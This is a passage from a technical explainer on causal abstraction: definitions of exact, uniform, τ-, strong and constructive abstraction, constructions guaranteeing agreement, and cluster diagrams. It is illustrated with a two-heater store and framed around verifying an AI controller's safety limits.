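The coarse equation is right on average, which may be enough for planning the store's heating. But its probabilities describe how the staff use the heaters. If an AI system takes over and always uses the first heater, the rise is 20 degrees every time. A distribution based on the system's habits would be accurate only until someone retrained the system or gave it a new goal. The fan is a better basis for a probability than the staff's habits because it mixes the air whoever operates the heater, although this assumes that the system can't switch the fan off.

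When an agent chooses the version and nobody can predict its choice, the cautious approach is to ignore the probabilities and assume the worst version. For a mean heating of up to 5, the largest possible mean rise in the unequal store is 4 times the mean heating. To stay within the 18-degree limit, the owner therefore has to cap the mean heating at 4.5, compared with about 5.1 if both heaters always had the same setting. This method would help little with total cholesterol, because the worst diet with a total of 190 is so much worse than the others that the bound would rule out nearly everything.

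### Projected abstractions

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* builds the assumption about versions into the coarse model. It drops the requirement that all versions of a coarse intervention have the same effect, and calls the result a projected abstraction. Projecting a variable away means removing it from a model and substituting its equation into the equations of the variables it affects. A projected abstraction projects away only part of a variable, keeping the coarse value and moving the lost detail into the exogenous factors.

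The paper's example has two insurance companies and three plans, two cheap and one expensive. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under the good cheap plan, 0.1 under the bad cheap plan, and 0.9 under the expensive plan. The first company provides the good cheap plan with probability 0.4, the bad one with probability 0.1, and the expensive one with probability 0.5. For the second company, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, and 0.5. A data scientist records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, and wants to know how a cheap plan affects approval. The probability of approval is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan is provided.

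To build the coarse model, one adds an exogenous variable that stands for which cheap plan it is. Its probabilities are those that the fine model gives once we know that the plan is cheap and which company provides it. For the first company, the probability of the good plan is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8, and for the second it is 0.2. The coarse equation for approval then uses the coarse value and the extra variable to reconstruct the plan, and applies the fine equation to it. This gives the probability of approval when someone sets the plan to "cheap":

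- first company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The paper proves that a model built this way agrees with the fine model on every question one can ask in coarse terms, including what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The proof depends on treating "set the plan to cheap" as a random draw from the cheap plans, with the probabilities above.

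The coarse model also needs an arrow from the company to approval, which the fine model lacks. The company affects approval only through the plan in the fine model. In the coarse model, it still affects approval after someone has fixed the plan as cheap, because the company's identity is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The paper tested the effect of leaving out such arrows, using coloured pictures of handwritten digits and a coarse variable that recorded only whether a picture was light or dark. A neural network model without the extra arrow did not learn the right answer however many examples it had, while the error of the model with the arrow fell as examples were added. The model with the arrow also did better than one trained on the full pictures, which had far more detail to learn.

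A projected abstraction no longer guarantees that the coarse prediction holds for each way of carrying out the intervention. If an AI system buys insurance for a firm's employees from the first company, and the firm tells it to choose a cheap plan, the coarse model predicts that 74% of claims will succeed. If the system always picks the bad plan, perhaps because it costs slightly less, only 10% will. The coarse model's calculation was correct, but the 74% applies to plans drawn as before.

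The draw also relies on probabilities from the system's past behaviour. The timer in the store only ever sets both heaters to 2 or both to 8, so the fine model gives no probabilities for how someone would produce a mean heating of 5. The paper notes that many distributions are possible and treats the prior probabilities as one useful general choice. For a system whose actions have no precedent, the modeller would have to get the probabilities from somewhere else, and any errors in them would carry over into a safety proof.

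### Soft interventions

All the interventions so far fix variables at constant values. Real actions often change how a variable responds without fixing it, as when someone reprograms the timer to give half its usual heat. A soft intervention represents such a change by replacing the variable's equation with another, which need not be constant but may not add causal connections. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's theory to soft interventions. It also proposes a stricter definition under which each soft intervention has only one translation, and gives the explicit form of that translation when each coarse variable summarises its own group of fine variables. Randomly drawing a cheap plan in a projected abstraction is a soft intervention on the fine model.

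A survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), gives one reason for the extension. A fine intervention may affect only some of the variables that a coarse variable summarises, which was the problem with turning the first heater to 10. That action doesn't correspond to any constant mean heating, but it does correspond to a new equation for the mean. If U is the timer's setting, the same for both heaters, the mean heating is normally U. With the first heater at 10, it becomes 5 + U/2, which gives the 6 and 9 calculated earlier, and the coarse equation of the equal store then correctly gives rises of 24 and 36. This depends on the timer giving both heaters the same setting. If their settings could differ, a coarse context that recorded only their mean would not be enough to work out the new equation.

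An AI controller usually follows a rule rather than applying one fixed setting. A soft intervention can describe such a rule, but by definition it can't add causal connections to the model. So if the controller reads a thermometer or checks the other heater before acting, the modeller must have included that connection from the start.

Fixed settings can cover such controllers if the coarse and fine models agree in each context separately. In any one context, the controller's rule produces one pair of heater settings, and the rooms warm as they would if a person had fixed that pair. The verifier's conclusion therefore holds for any rule the controller follows, as long as the coarse model is right about every pair in every context and the proof covers every coarse setting in every coarse context.

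Agreement between probabilities is not enough for this. Suppose the wind determines each day, with equal probability, which of the two heaters is weaker, and the allowed interventions use one heater at a time. Turning either heater to 10 then gives a mean heating of 5, and a mean rise of 20 degrees on half of days and 15 on the other half. Because these probabilities are the same for both heaters, a coarse model that leaves out which one is on matches the fine model exactly and predicts an average rise of 17.5 degrees. But a controller that checks the wind before choosing a heater can get 20 degrees every day.

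## Checking exact agreement

In the windy store, the coarse model gave the right probabilities for every allowed intervention but could not predict what a controller that watches the wind would achieve. Whether such a model agrees with the fine one depends on the definition of agreement. Beckers and Halpern rank five definitions by strictness and justify most of the steps to a stricter definition with models that satisfy the weaker one but shouldn't. The definitions differ in what has to match (probabilities, or the outcome in each context), who decides how interventions translate, and which interventions the modeller may leave out.

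### Two routes through an election

All five definitions use the agreement condition, which requires two routes from an allowed fine intervention i to lead to the same coarse outcome:

```
fine intervention i ------ run the fine model ------> fine outcome
        |                                                  |
  translate with ω                                 summarise with τ
        |                                                  |
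        v                                                  v
coarse intervention ω(i) -- run the coarse model --> coarse outcome
```

For probabilities, this means that for every allowed intervention i and every coarse state w,

P_coarse(w under ω(i)) = P_fine(τ(v) = w under i)

The right-hand side adds up the probabilities of all the fine states v that τ maps to w.

In the fine model of the 99-voter election, each voter has an exogenous factor that determines how that voter responds to each of the four combinations of advertisements. The coarse model has only the advertisements, the three bloc totals and the winner. The only allowed interventions set one or both advertisements.

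Suppose the campaign runs only the first advertisement, in a context where 20 members of the first bloc, 15 of the second and 16 of the third then vote in favour. On the first route, the fine model gives 99 separate votes and a total of 51, which τ summarises as (20, 15, 16, passed). On the other route, the intervention stays the same when translated, because the coarse model keeps the advertisements. The coarse context records how many members of each bloc would vote in favour under each combination of advertisements, so the coarse model also gives 20, 15 and 16. These add up to a majority, so the proposition passes. The two routes give the same result in every context, so the probabilities match as well.

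Beckers and Halpern assume that all members of a bloc have the same probability of voting in favour, given the advertisements. This is a good reason to group them, but agreement doesn't depend on it. Any three groups of 33 voters would work, because the winner depends only on the total.

### Exact transformation

The weakest definition, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced, requires the agreement condition to hold for probabilities. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if some state map τ and intervention map ω satisfy the equation above for every allowed fine intervention. The intervention map must also preserve order, and every allowed coarse intervention must be the translation of at least one fine intervention, so that anyone who can carry out the fine interventions can also carry out the coarse ones.

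This leaves the modeller a lot of freedom. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated models, such as the store and the election. In each model, a single context has probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Suppose the timer always sets both heaters to 2, so the equal store is always in the state (2, 2, 8, 8). Suppose also that the election always has the same result, and let τ map every state of the store to that result. Both routes then lead to the same result with probability 1, so the election is an exact transformation of the store. A state map in the other direction makes the store an exact transformation of the election.

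Beckers and Halpern object that the condition doesn't constrain how the coarse model behaves in contexts that never produce a state with positive probability. If few interventions are allowed, or few contexts have positive probability, the coarse model can behave in almost any way and still satisfy the condition.

### Uniform transformation

The remedy that Beckers and Halpern propose is to stop relying on one distribution. In a uniform transformation, the same τ and ω must work for every distribution over fine contexts, although each may need its own distribution over coarse contexts. They prove that this is equivalent to agreement context by context. There must be a context map, here written κ, that assigns a coarse context to each fine context u so that for every allowed intervention i,

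τ(Fine(u, i)) = Coarse(κ(u), ω(i))

Fine(u, i) is the state that the fine model reaches in context u under intervention i, and Coarse is defined the same way for the coarse model. When the list of interventions is finite, κ must exist. If all the probability is on a single fine context, each intervention has one certain outcome. The coarse model can match all of these outcomes only if some coarse context produces every one of them, and κ can map the fine context to that coarse context.

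The unequal store with a single dial shows the difference from an exact transformation. The allowed interventions are to leave the heaters to the timer or to turn the dial, which gives both heaters the same setting. The timer also gives both the same setting with probability 1, so the equation mean rise = 3.5 × mean heating gives the right probabilities in either case. The coarse model is therefore an exact transformation.

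Now suppose that a faulty timer could set the heaters to 10 and 0, an event to which the model gives probability zero. Without intervention, the store then has a mean heating of 5 and a mean rise of 20. If someone turns the dial to 5, the mean heating is still 5, but the mean rise drops to 17.5. No coarse model with these two variables can reproduce this, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. The coarse model is therefore not a uniform transformation, and anyone who relies on it assumes that the timer never fails. If the fault is physically impossible, the modeller can use one exogenous factor for both heaters in the fine model, and the coarse model then passes.

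Beckers and Halpern write that neither of the two unrelated models is a uniform transformation of the other. This is false for the state maps they specify. Since τ maps every state of the store to the same election result, κ can map every context of the store to the one election context that produces that result. The two routes then agree in every context. The actual problem with the example is that τ does not depend on the state of the store, and only the next definition rules this out.

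Checking for agreement in every context misses two more faults. One is in the pair of two-variable models described earlier, which pass only because the modeller translates "set X1" as "set both variables".

The other fault is a "coarse" model with more detail than the fine one. For example, the coarse model could be a copy of the equal store with an extra variable, a master switch. With the switch on, the copy behaves like the store. With the switch off, its equations can be anything, so the heaters might cool the rooms. The state map τ leaves the store's variables unchanged and adds the value "on" for the switch, and no allowed intervention acts on the switch. The two models then agree in every context if κ always gives a coarse context with the switch on. But the copy's equations for when the switch is off have no basis in the fine model.

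### τ-abstraction

A coarse model is a τ-abstraction of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

- Every coarse state is the summary of at least one fine state.
- There is a context map κ that satisfies the equation above, and every coarse context corresponds to at least one fine context.
- The allowed coarse interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed fine ones, using the intervention map derived from τ.

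The first condition excludes the master switch, because no state of the store has "switch off" as its summary. It also excludes the store and the election, because τ reaches only one of the election's many possible states. The second condition requires every coarse context to have a counterpart in the fine model. This matters to a verifier because the coarse equations could otherwise behave arbitrarily in contexts without one. The third condition excludes the mismatched translations.

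A τ-abstraction doesn't need a probability distribution. For any distribution over the fine contexts, κ gives the matching distribution over the coarse contexts, and the agreement condition for probabilities holds automatically.

### Strong abstraction and the falling stone

The modeller can still choose the list of allowed interventions, and might leave out the awkward ones. A strong abstraction removes that choice, so the claim that one model abstracts the other no longer depends on a chosen list. The coarse model must be a τ-abstraction when the list contains every fine intervention that has a translation, and the translations must include every possible intervention on the coarse variables.

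The overlapping pixel counts, one for the upper half of a grid and one for the left half, fail because no fine intervention sets one count and leaves the other free. The coarse model of the three lamps fails because the intervention "turn the shared lamp off" has an effect but translates to doing nothing. Both examples are still τ-abstractions for a suitable list of interventions.

Sometimes the stricter definition asks too much, as with the falling object that Beckers and Halpern summarise by its kinetic and potential energy. With velocity v, height h and mass m, the state map is

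τ(v, h, m) = (½·m·v², 9.81·m·h)

A stone with a mass of 1 kilogram is one metre above the ground and moving at one metre per second. Its kinetic energy is 0.5 joules and its potential energy is 9.81 joules. If an intervention sets the mass to 2 kilograms, velocity and height stay the same, and the energies become 1 and 19.62 joules. But the derived map translates this intervention into no intervention on the coarse model, which leaves the energies at 0.5 and 9.81 joules. For exact agreement, the same coarse context would have to give the energies (0.5·m, 9.81·m) for every possible mass m, which is impossible.

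Beckers and Halpern keep the coarse model but shorten the list of allowed interventions. One may leave the stone alone or set its velocity, height and mass together, which corresponds to setting both energies in the coarse model. For that list, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction. The shorter list is enough for studying falling stones, since their mass doesn't change as they fall. But it would leave out important interventions for a rocket that burns fuel or an aircraft that drops its cargo.

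If there is only one stone, it is neater to treat its mass as a constant. Kinetic energy then depends only on velocity, and potential energy only on height. The coarse model is now a strong abstraction and also meets the strictest definition.

### Constructive abstraction

A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables. This makes translation easy. Setting a coarse variable means setting all the fine variables in its group to values with the right summary, and setting two coarse variables means doing this for both groups. The coarse model of the equal store is a constructive abstraction.

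The election becomes one if we allow more interventions, including those that fix all 33 votes in a bloc. It then matters that all votes count equally. Suppose that one member of the first bloc has two votes, and compare two interventions that each put 20 members of that bloc and 15 of each other bloc in favour. The first includes the member with two votes among the 20, and the second does not. The proposition wins with 51 of the 100 votes under the first intervention and ties with 50 under the second. Both interventions have the same translation, so the coarse model is wrong about at least one of them.

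This last step was not a response to a counterexample. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is also constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions, and Lorenz and Tull still describe this as a conjecture in 2026. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and all three applications that Rubenstein and colleagues give for exact transformations are constructive.

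Requiring separate groups of fine variables can be too restrictive in machine learning, where a coarse variable may correspond to something spread over many parts of a network. Lorenz and Tull formalise an alternative in which the modeller first recodes the fine variables reversibly, then looks for separate groups among the recoded variables.

In the unequal store, one can recode the two heater settings as their mean and their difference, X1 − X2. The coarse equation

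mean rise = 3.5 × mean heating + 0.25 × difference

is then exact, although each of the two causes depends on both heaters. To set only the mean to 5, one moves both heaters by the same amount. If the timer has them at 8 and 4, they go to 7 and 3, and the mean rise is 18.5 in both models. This intervention doesn't fix either heater at a constant, because their settings still depend on the difference that the timer chose. (The example assumes that the heaters can take any setting. With limits of 0 and 10, some pairs of mean and difference would be impossible.)

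### Combining interventions and stacking models

Agents usually act more than once, so it matters that ω preserves order, meaning that whenever one fine intervention extends another, its translation extends the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the coarse model then agrees with the fine model at each stage of a sequence of actions. Suppose someone sets both heaters in the equal store to 6, then also uses air conditioners to hold both rooms at a rise of 20. In the coarse model, the first action sets the mean heating to 6 and brings the mean rise to 24, and the second holds the mean rise at 20 without undoing the first.

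The converse must not be a requirement. Heater settings of 10 and 2 have the same translation as settings of 6 and 6, so each translation extends the other. If the converse were required, the two fine interventions would also have to extend each other, which is possible only if they are identical. The coarse model could then never merge two different interventions, and merging them is much of the reason for having a coarse model.

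Preserving order doesn't cover an agent that changes an earlier setting, for instance by setting both heaters to 2 and later to 8, since neither intervention extends the other. Lorenz and Tull suggest covering this case with the stricter requirement that translating a sequence of interventions should give the same result as performing the translations one after another. They report that constructive abstractions always satisfy this requirement.

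Rubenstein and colleagues also show that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, and Beckers and Halpern prove the same for uniform transformations. In the equal store, someone might simplify the two means further, to "is the mean heating above 5?" and "is the mean rise above 20?". The resulting yes-or-no model is exact for the means, because the mean rise is four times the mean heating, so it is also exact for the heaters and rooms. With the heaters at 10 and 2, both answers in the model are correctly yes.

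Different people can therefore check different steps. A physicist might use a model of molecules to justify a model of air flow, and an engineer might then use the air flow model to justify a model of room temperatures. But their lists of allowed interventions have to be compatible. If the physicist checked heaters and open windows but the engineer checked only heaters, the combined result covers only heaters.

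### Agreement mechanism by mechanism

Several researchers have restated these ideas in category theory. Lorenz and Tull credit Rischel's master's thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models* (2020), with one widely used notion of abstraction, and they credit a 2021 paper by Rischel and Weichwald with studying how abstractions compose. They consider the approach in Otsuka and Saigo's *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2022) better suited to equivalent models than to cases where one model is coarser than the other.

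Lorenz and Tull separate a model's wiring (which variables feed into which equations) from the functions or probabilities in those equations. A question such as "what happens if someone fixes the votes of the first bloc?" then corresponds to a diagram with those votes as open inputs, so one diagram covers every value they could be fixed to. They define an abstraction as a set of summary maps for which the two routes agree on every such question. Category theorists call this a natural transformation. Natural transformations compose, so we need no separate theory for stacking models.

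This formulation also makes it natural to ask for agreement on parts of a model. The five definitions compare only whole-model results: one intervenes, lets all the equations run, and looks at the outcome. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter kind of constructive abstraction in which each coarse equation must match its own piece of the fine model. For a coarse variable X, this means

c(τ(p)) = τ_X(f(p))

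Here p contains the values of the fine variables in the groups that belong to X's direct causes, f(p) contains the values that the fine equations give for X's own group, and c is the coarse equation for X. In the equal store, p is a pair of heater settings, f(p) is the two temperature rises, and both sides of the equation equal 2·X1 + 2·X2.

A model can be right as a whole without passing this test. Suppose a fan in the equal store, running at speed F, moves heat from the first room to the second, lowering the first room's rise by F degrees and increasing the second's by the same amount. The coarse model's variables are the fan speed, the mean heating and the mean rise. The fan does not change the mean rise, so the fan speed does not appear in the coarse equation for the mean rise. This model is a constructive abstraction, and it is right about every intervention on the fan, the two heaters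 together or the two rooms together.

But in the fine model, the fan affects both rooms, and the coarse model is right only because the two effects cancel. If heat escapes from the duct, the mean rise depends on the fan, and the coarse model is missing an arrow from the fan to the mean rise. Someone who compared only whole-model results would not have seen that the agreement depended on this cancellation.

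Lorenz and Tull prove that the arrows alone are enough to detect such cases. The test traces the fine arrows backwards from a coarse variable's group and stops at the groups of that variable's direct causes in the coarse model. A constructive abstraction between deterministic models also agrees mechanism by mechanism exactly when this search never reaches the group of any other coarse variable. In the store with the fan, tracing back from the rooms leads to the fan, which isn't a direct cause of the mean rise in the coarse model. For models with random mechanisms, the natural version of the condition also requires that searches from different coarse variables share no fine variable.

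The election example also meets the stricter version. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions do, and whether we should expect every good one to. We can define agreement by mechanism without mentioning interventions, which is part of its appeal. An intervention removes some equations and leaves the others unchanged, so if each coarse equation matches its own piece of the fine model, the remaining equations still match after the intervention.

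### Choosing a definition and checking a finite model

The lack of consensus that Lorenz and Tull report, about which notion suits which situation, extends even to the names. Their "strong causal abstraction" is not the strong abstraction of Beckers and Halpern, because it also allows interventions that don't fix variables at constants. Beckers and Halpern themselves think that the weaker definitions suit some applications better. A modeller therefore has to choose according to what the coarse model is for, and the counterexamples suggest a procedure:

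1. Decide whether probabilities are enough. An exact transformation is adequate for forecasts if the distribution over contexts will stay the same and nobody chooses interventions after observing the context. Otherwise, require agreement in every context.
2. Derive the intervention map from the state map, and put everything that the system can do on the list. If an action has no translation, change the coarse variables. The target is now a τ-abstraction.
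3. Require a strong abstraction if the proof will cover every setting of the coarse variables, or if someone may extend the list later. The simplest way to get one is usually to look for separate groups.
4. Search for two allowed interventions that have the same translation but, in some context, lead to different coarse outcomes. A single such pair shows that no coarse model with these variables can be right in every context.
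5. If there is no such pair, make a table of coarse outcomes for the fine model, with a row for each context and a column for each allowed intervention. Make another for the coarse model, using the translated interventions. Every row of the first table must appear in the second, and for a τ-abstraction, every row of the second must also appear in the first.

To check an exact transformation instead, one weights the rows by their probabilities and compares the two tables column by column.

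Suppose the store's heaters have whole-number settings from 0 to 10. There are 121 contexts and 122 allowed interventions: doing nothing, or setting both heaters in one of 121 ways. A complete table has 14,762 entries, but the context doesn't matter once an intervention sets both heaters, so 242 runs of the fine model are enough. The equal store passes, but the unequal store fails almost at once because settings of 1 and 0 give a mean rise of 2, while settings of 0 and 1 give 1.5.

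The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. If a fine model has n yes-or-no variables, each with its own yes-or-no exogenous factor, there are 2^n contexts and 3^n interventions, because one can set each variable to yes, set it to no, or leave it alone. The full table therefore has 6^n entries. At a million runs per second, a model with 10 variables takes about a minute, and a model with 20 takes more than a century. In the election, each voter can respond to the four combinations of advertisements in 16 ways, which gives about 6 × 10^119 contexts.

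Checking mechanism by mechanism can take far less computation. Suppose the 20 variables form a chain of ten pairs, where each pair corresponds to one coarse variable and depends only on the previous pair and its own two exogenous factors. Each coarse equation then requires checking at most 16 cases, for a total of at most 160, compared with 3.7 × 10^15 entries in the full table.

If even this is too much, the modeller can test a sample of contexts and interventions. One mismatch disproves exact agreement, but matches alone can't prove it unless every case is tested. For the election, the modeller can easily prove agreement without enumerating cases, because adding up 99 votes gives the same total as adding them up bloc by bloc. Large models need an argument of this kind, and for some types of system one already exists.

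## Constructions that guarantee exact agreement

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three constructions always give an exact coarse model: leaving variables out, averaging groups of variables in a linear model, and replacing a process over time with the state in which it settles. A modeller who uses them doesn't need to check each combination of context and intervention. The theorems are about exact transformations, which compare only probabilities, but the constructions also match outcomes in every context, meaning for each setting of the outside factors.

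### Leaving variables out

A modeller can always drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. Suppose the equal store has an electricity meter whose reading depends on the heaters. The meter's reading appears in no other equation, so deleting it changes no other value. This is true even if people tamper with the meter, because the intervention map ignores the tampering.

In a model without causal loops, a modeller can also drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets. Suppose each heater warms a metal panel, and the panels warm the rooms:

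- P1 = 10·X1 and P2 = 10·X2
- Y1 = 0.3·P1 + 0.1·P2
- Y2 = 0.1·P1 + 0.3·P2

Substituting the panel equations into the room equations gives Y1 = 3·X1 + X2 and Y2 = X1 + 3·X2, which is the equal store. The general proof uses the same substitution. Allowed interventions never replace a panel's equation, so under each of them the substituted equations have the same solution as the originals.

The effects of a dropped variable inherit any outside factors it had. For example, a fine model might include the timer, which sets both heaters. Once the modeller drops the timer, the two heaters have outside factors that always agree. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the theorem would fail if outside factors had to be independent, as much of the literature requires.

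The construction fails when someone can act on the dropped variable. If an employee keeps the first panel cold while the first heater is at 10 and the second is off, neither room warms, but the coarse model predicts a rise of 30 degrees in the first room. Whether the construction works depends on which variables can be acted on, so giving an AI system a new tool can invalidate a coarse model even though nothing about the store has changed.

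An exact abstraction can also omit the variables that matter most. For example, if an employee's heatstroke affects nothing else in the model, the theorem allows the modeller to delete that variable, and only the safety specification gives a reason to keep it.

### Averaging in a linear model

The second construction starts with n causes, W1 to Wn, and m effects, each of which is a weighted sum of the causes plus an outside factor:

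Zi = Ai1·W1 + … + Ain·Wn + Fi

The allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting all the causes, setting all the effects, or setting all the causes and effects. The outside factors can have any joint distribution. The coefficients form a table A with one row per effect and one column per cause. The theorem requires every column to have the same sum, a, which is the total effect of one unit of any cause.

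To prove the theorem, add up the effects and collect the terms for each cause. Each cause is then multiplied by its column sum, which is always a, so

mean of Z = (a/m)·(W1 + … + Wn) + mean of F = (a·n/m)·(mean of W) + mean of F

The mean effect depends on the causes only through their mean. (The published theorem gives the slope as a/m. That is the slope for the total of the causes, and the mean needs the extra factor n. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that an exact coarse model exists.)

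In the equal store, one unit of heating from the first heater warms the first room by 3 degrees and the second by 1, a total of 4. One unit from the second heater warms them by 1 and 3 degrees, also a total of 4. With two heaters and two rooms, the slope is 4·2/2 = 4, so the mean rise is 4 times the mean heating, however the heating is split.

The construction fails in the unequal store, where the column sums are 4 and 3. Moving one unit of heating from the second heater to the first leaves the mean heating unchanged but increases the mean temperature rise by half a degree. The same argument applies to any two columns with different sums. If people can set the causes freely, equal sums are therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

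The condition doesn't restrict where the heat goes. If both heaters sent all their heat to the first room (Y1 = 4·X1 + 4·X2, Y2 = 0), the same coarse equation would still be exact.

Even with identical heaters, averaging fails if the effects aren't linear. Suppose the dials control electric current. Heat grows with the square of the current, so one heater at 10 gives off twice as much heat as two heaters at 5. The construction also fails if people can set one heater alone, since that doesn't determine the mean.

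Unequal sums are easier to handle. In a linear model, any weighted sum of the effects has an exact coarse cause, which weights each cause in proportion to its total contribution to that sum. In the unequal store, this gives 4·X1 + 3·X2. But the modeller needs to know the coefficients to find the right weights, and each further coarse effect may need another coarse cause.

### Replacing a process by its equilibrium

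The store's equations give each room a single temperature rise, although a real room takes time to warm. Suppose that the equal store's equations describe where the temperatures settle. Each hour, a room keeps five eighths of its rise, gains an eighth of the other room's, and gains one degree per unit on its own heater:

- next Y1 = 0.625·Y1 + 0.125·Y2 + X1
- next Y2 = 0.125·Y1 + 0.625·Y2 + X2

If the heater settings stay the same, the rises approach 3·X1 + X2 and X1 + 3·X2.

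The theorem covers any process in which the next state is a table of coefficients A times the current state, plus outside factors E. It has three conditions:

- The outside factors are the same at every step.
- An intervention holds its chosen variables at constant values for all time.
- A is a contraction, which means that each step reduces the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion.

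The state map then sends a whole history to the state it approaches, and the coarse equation for variable i is

Yi = (sum of Aij·Yj over all j other than i, plus Ei) / (1 − Aii)

The proof first shows that holding some variables constant leaves the process a contraction. A contraction has exactly one state that a further step doesn't change, and the process approaches that state from any starting point. In that state, each variable's next value equals its current value, and solving for that value gives the variable's coarse equation. Rubenstein and colleagues add that the process need not be linear, although it may then be impossible to write the coarse equations explicitly.

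For the store, the heater settings are the constant outside factors, and the coarse equations are Y1 = Y2/3 + (8/3)·X1 and Y2 = Y1/3 + (8/3)·X2. These equations form a loop because each room depends on the other, even though every value in the hourly process depends only on the hour before.

The loop matters when someone acts on just one room. With the heaters at 4 and 6, the rooms settle at 18 and 22 degrees. If an air conditioner holds the first room at 20, the second settles at about 22.7. The equal store's original equations calculate each room's temperature from the heaters alone, so they still put the second room at 22. If the store works this way, those equations are exact for interventions that set the heaters or hold both rooms, but not for those that hold only one.

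The theorem doesn't cover a controller that changes the heaters every hour, because its interventions don't hold anything constant. It also doesn't cover a store where the weather changes faster than the rooms settle, or a process that never settles. For example, if each room kept nine tenths of its rise and gained a fifth of the other's, both would get hotter without limit.

Even when the process does settle, the equilibrium model leaves out what happens on the way. Suppose again that neither room may warm by more than 30 degrees. Both heaters have been at 7.5 for a long time when the controller switches the first to 10 and the second off. Both settings pass in the equilibrium model, which predicts rises of 30 and 30 degrees before the switch, and 30 and 10 after it. The hourly process gives this:

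| Hours after the switch | First room | Second room | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 15.5 | 24.2 |
| Eventually | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The first room exceeds the limit because its heater is already at full power while the second room is still warm and passing heat to it. If 33 degrees ruins the stock, cooling the room to 30 later doesn't help.

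A limit on the mean rise would have been safe. Both columns of the hourly coefficients sum to 0.75, so the mean follows its own equation: next mean = 0.75·mean + mean heating. Each hour, the mean moves a quarter of the way to its new equilibrium, so it never overshoots. If the mean starts within its limit and the equilibrium for every setting is also within that limit, the mean stays there however often the controller switches. For the individual rooms, the modeller has to represent time in the coarse model or prove a separate bound on the peaks.

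### Cluster diagrams

A modeller who doesn't know the equations may still know which variables affect which. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) shows how to coarsen a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The modeller partitions the variables into clusters and draws an arrow from one cluster to another if any variable in the first directly affects any variable in the second. A two-headed arrow joins two clusters if a hidden factor affects a variable in each. The result is a cluster diagram if the arrows between clusters form no loop.

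Such a graph is useful because one can apply do-calculus to it, Pearl's three rules for rewriting questions about interventions. The rules can sometimes turn "what happens if someone sets X?" into an expression that contains only probabilities from data collected without intervening, in which case the effect of X is identifiable. Each rule applies only if the graph shows that certain variables are separated, meaning that no open path of arrows connects them. Anand and colleagues prove that the rules are valid on cluster diagrams.

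This is because clustering keeps every path that could carry influence or correlation from one cluster to another. So if two clusters are separated in the coarse graph, they are also separated in the fine graph, and the rule applies there too.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* extends the result to graphs from which the modeller also deletes variables. The modeller can delete a variable only if it has at most one direct effect, because deleting a common cause would hide a correlation. The modeller then draws an arrow from each of the variable's direct causes to its direct effect, if it has one. Lorenz and Tull report that the paper's definition of abstraction needs a correction. The result for clustering alone doesn't depend on that definition, since Anand and colleagues proved it separately.

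Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, offer a way to drop common causes as well. In their example, smoking and air pollution both cause unmeasurable tar deposits, which cause both lung cancer and shortness of breath. If the modeller clusters tar with smoking or pollution, they can no longer intervene on those two causes independently. If they cluster it with one of the illnesses, that illness becomes a direct cause of the other in the diagram. In a partial cluster diagram, the modeller drops the tar, draws arrows from both causes to both illnesses, and adds a two-headed arrow between the illnesses. The two-headed arrow has the same role as the shared outside factors in Rubenstein and colleagues' construction.

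An effect may be identifiable in the fine graph but not in the coarse one. In *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification*, Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues (2026) give examples and describe a class of clusters for which this can't happen. With other clusters, a modeller who finds that an effect isn't identifiable in the coarse graph has reason to check the fine one.

The ban on loops between clusters is a more serious restriction. Suppose that no heat passes between the rooms and that a thermostat in the first room controls the second heater. The first heater then affects the first room, which affects the second heater, which affects the second room. This chain has no loop, but putting the heaters in one cluster and the rooms in another creates one, because each cluster then affects the other. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) notes that clusters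 are likely to form loops in practice and provides a version of do-calculus that allows them. It covers interventions on whole clusters and leaves interventions on single variables to future work.

### What a valid graph leaves open

Schooltink and Zennaro stress that a cluster diagram describes a collection of models with the same structure. Both stores have the diagram "heaters → rooms", and a store where the heaters cooled the rooms would have it too, so a verifier can't derive a temperature limit from the arrow.

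Do-calculus can give numerical answers if there are data to put into its formulas. In either store, it correctly equates the effect of setting the heaters with what happens on days when the timer chooses the same settings. But the timer only sets both heaters to 2 or both to 8, so the records include no days with settings of 10 and 2. Nykänen and colleagues avoid such gaps by assuming that every combination of values has a positive probability.

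The clusters also retain all their detail. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) states that intervening on a cluster means setting every variable in it, so "heaters" in the diagram stands for the pair (X1, X2). For any cluster diagram, there is a coarse model that matches the fine one numerically, but each of its variables is a complete list of the variables in a cluster, so it has as many numbers as the fine model. The diagram doesn't justify replacing each list with its mean.

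Schooltink and Zennaro prove that cluster diagrams correspond to numerically consistent abstractions when each coarse value stands for exactly one combination of fine values, which rules out averages. They show how the correspondence can fail otherwise. Let Y = X·Z, where X is 1 or 2 and Z is any odd number, and let the coarse model record only whether Y is odd or even. Whether Y is odd or even depends only on X, so the arrow from Z to Y in the cluster diagram is unnecessary. Merging values can also make an extra arrow necessary, like the one from the insurance company to claim approval in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*.

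### How often real systems meet the conditions

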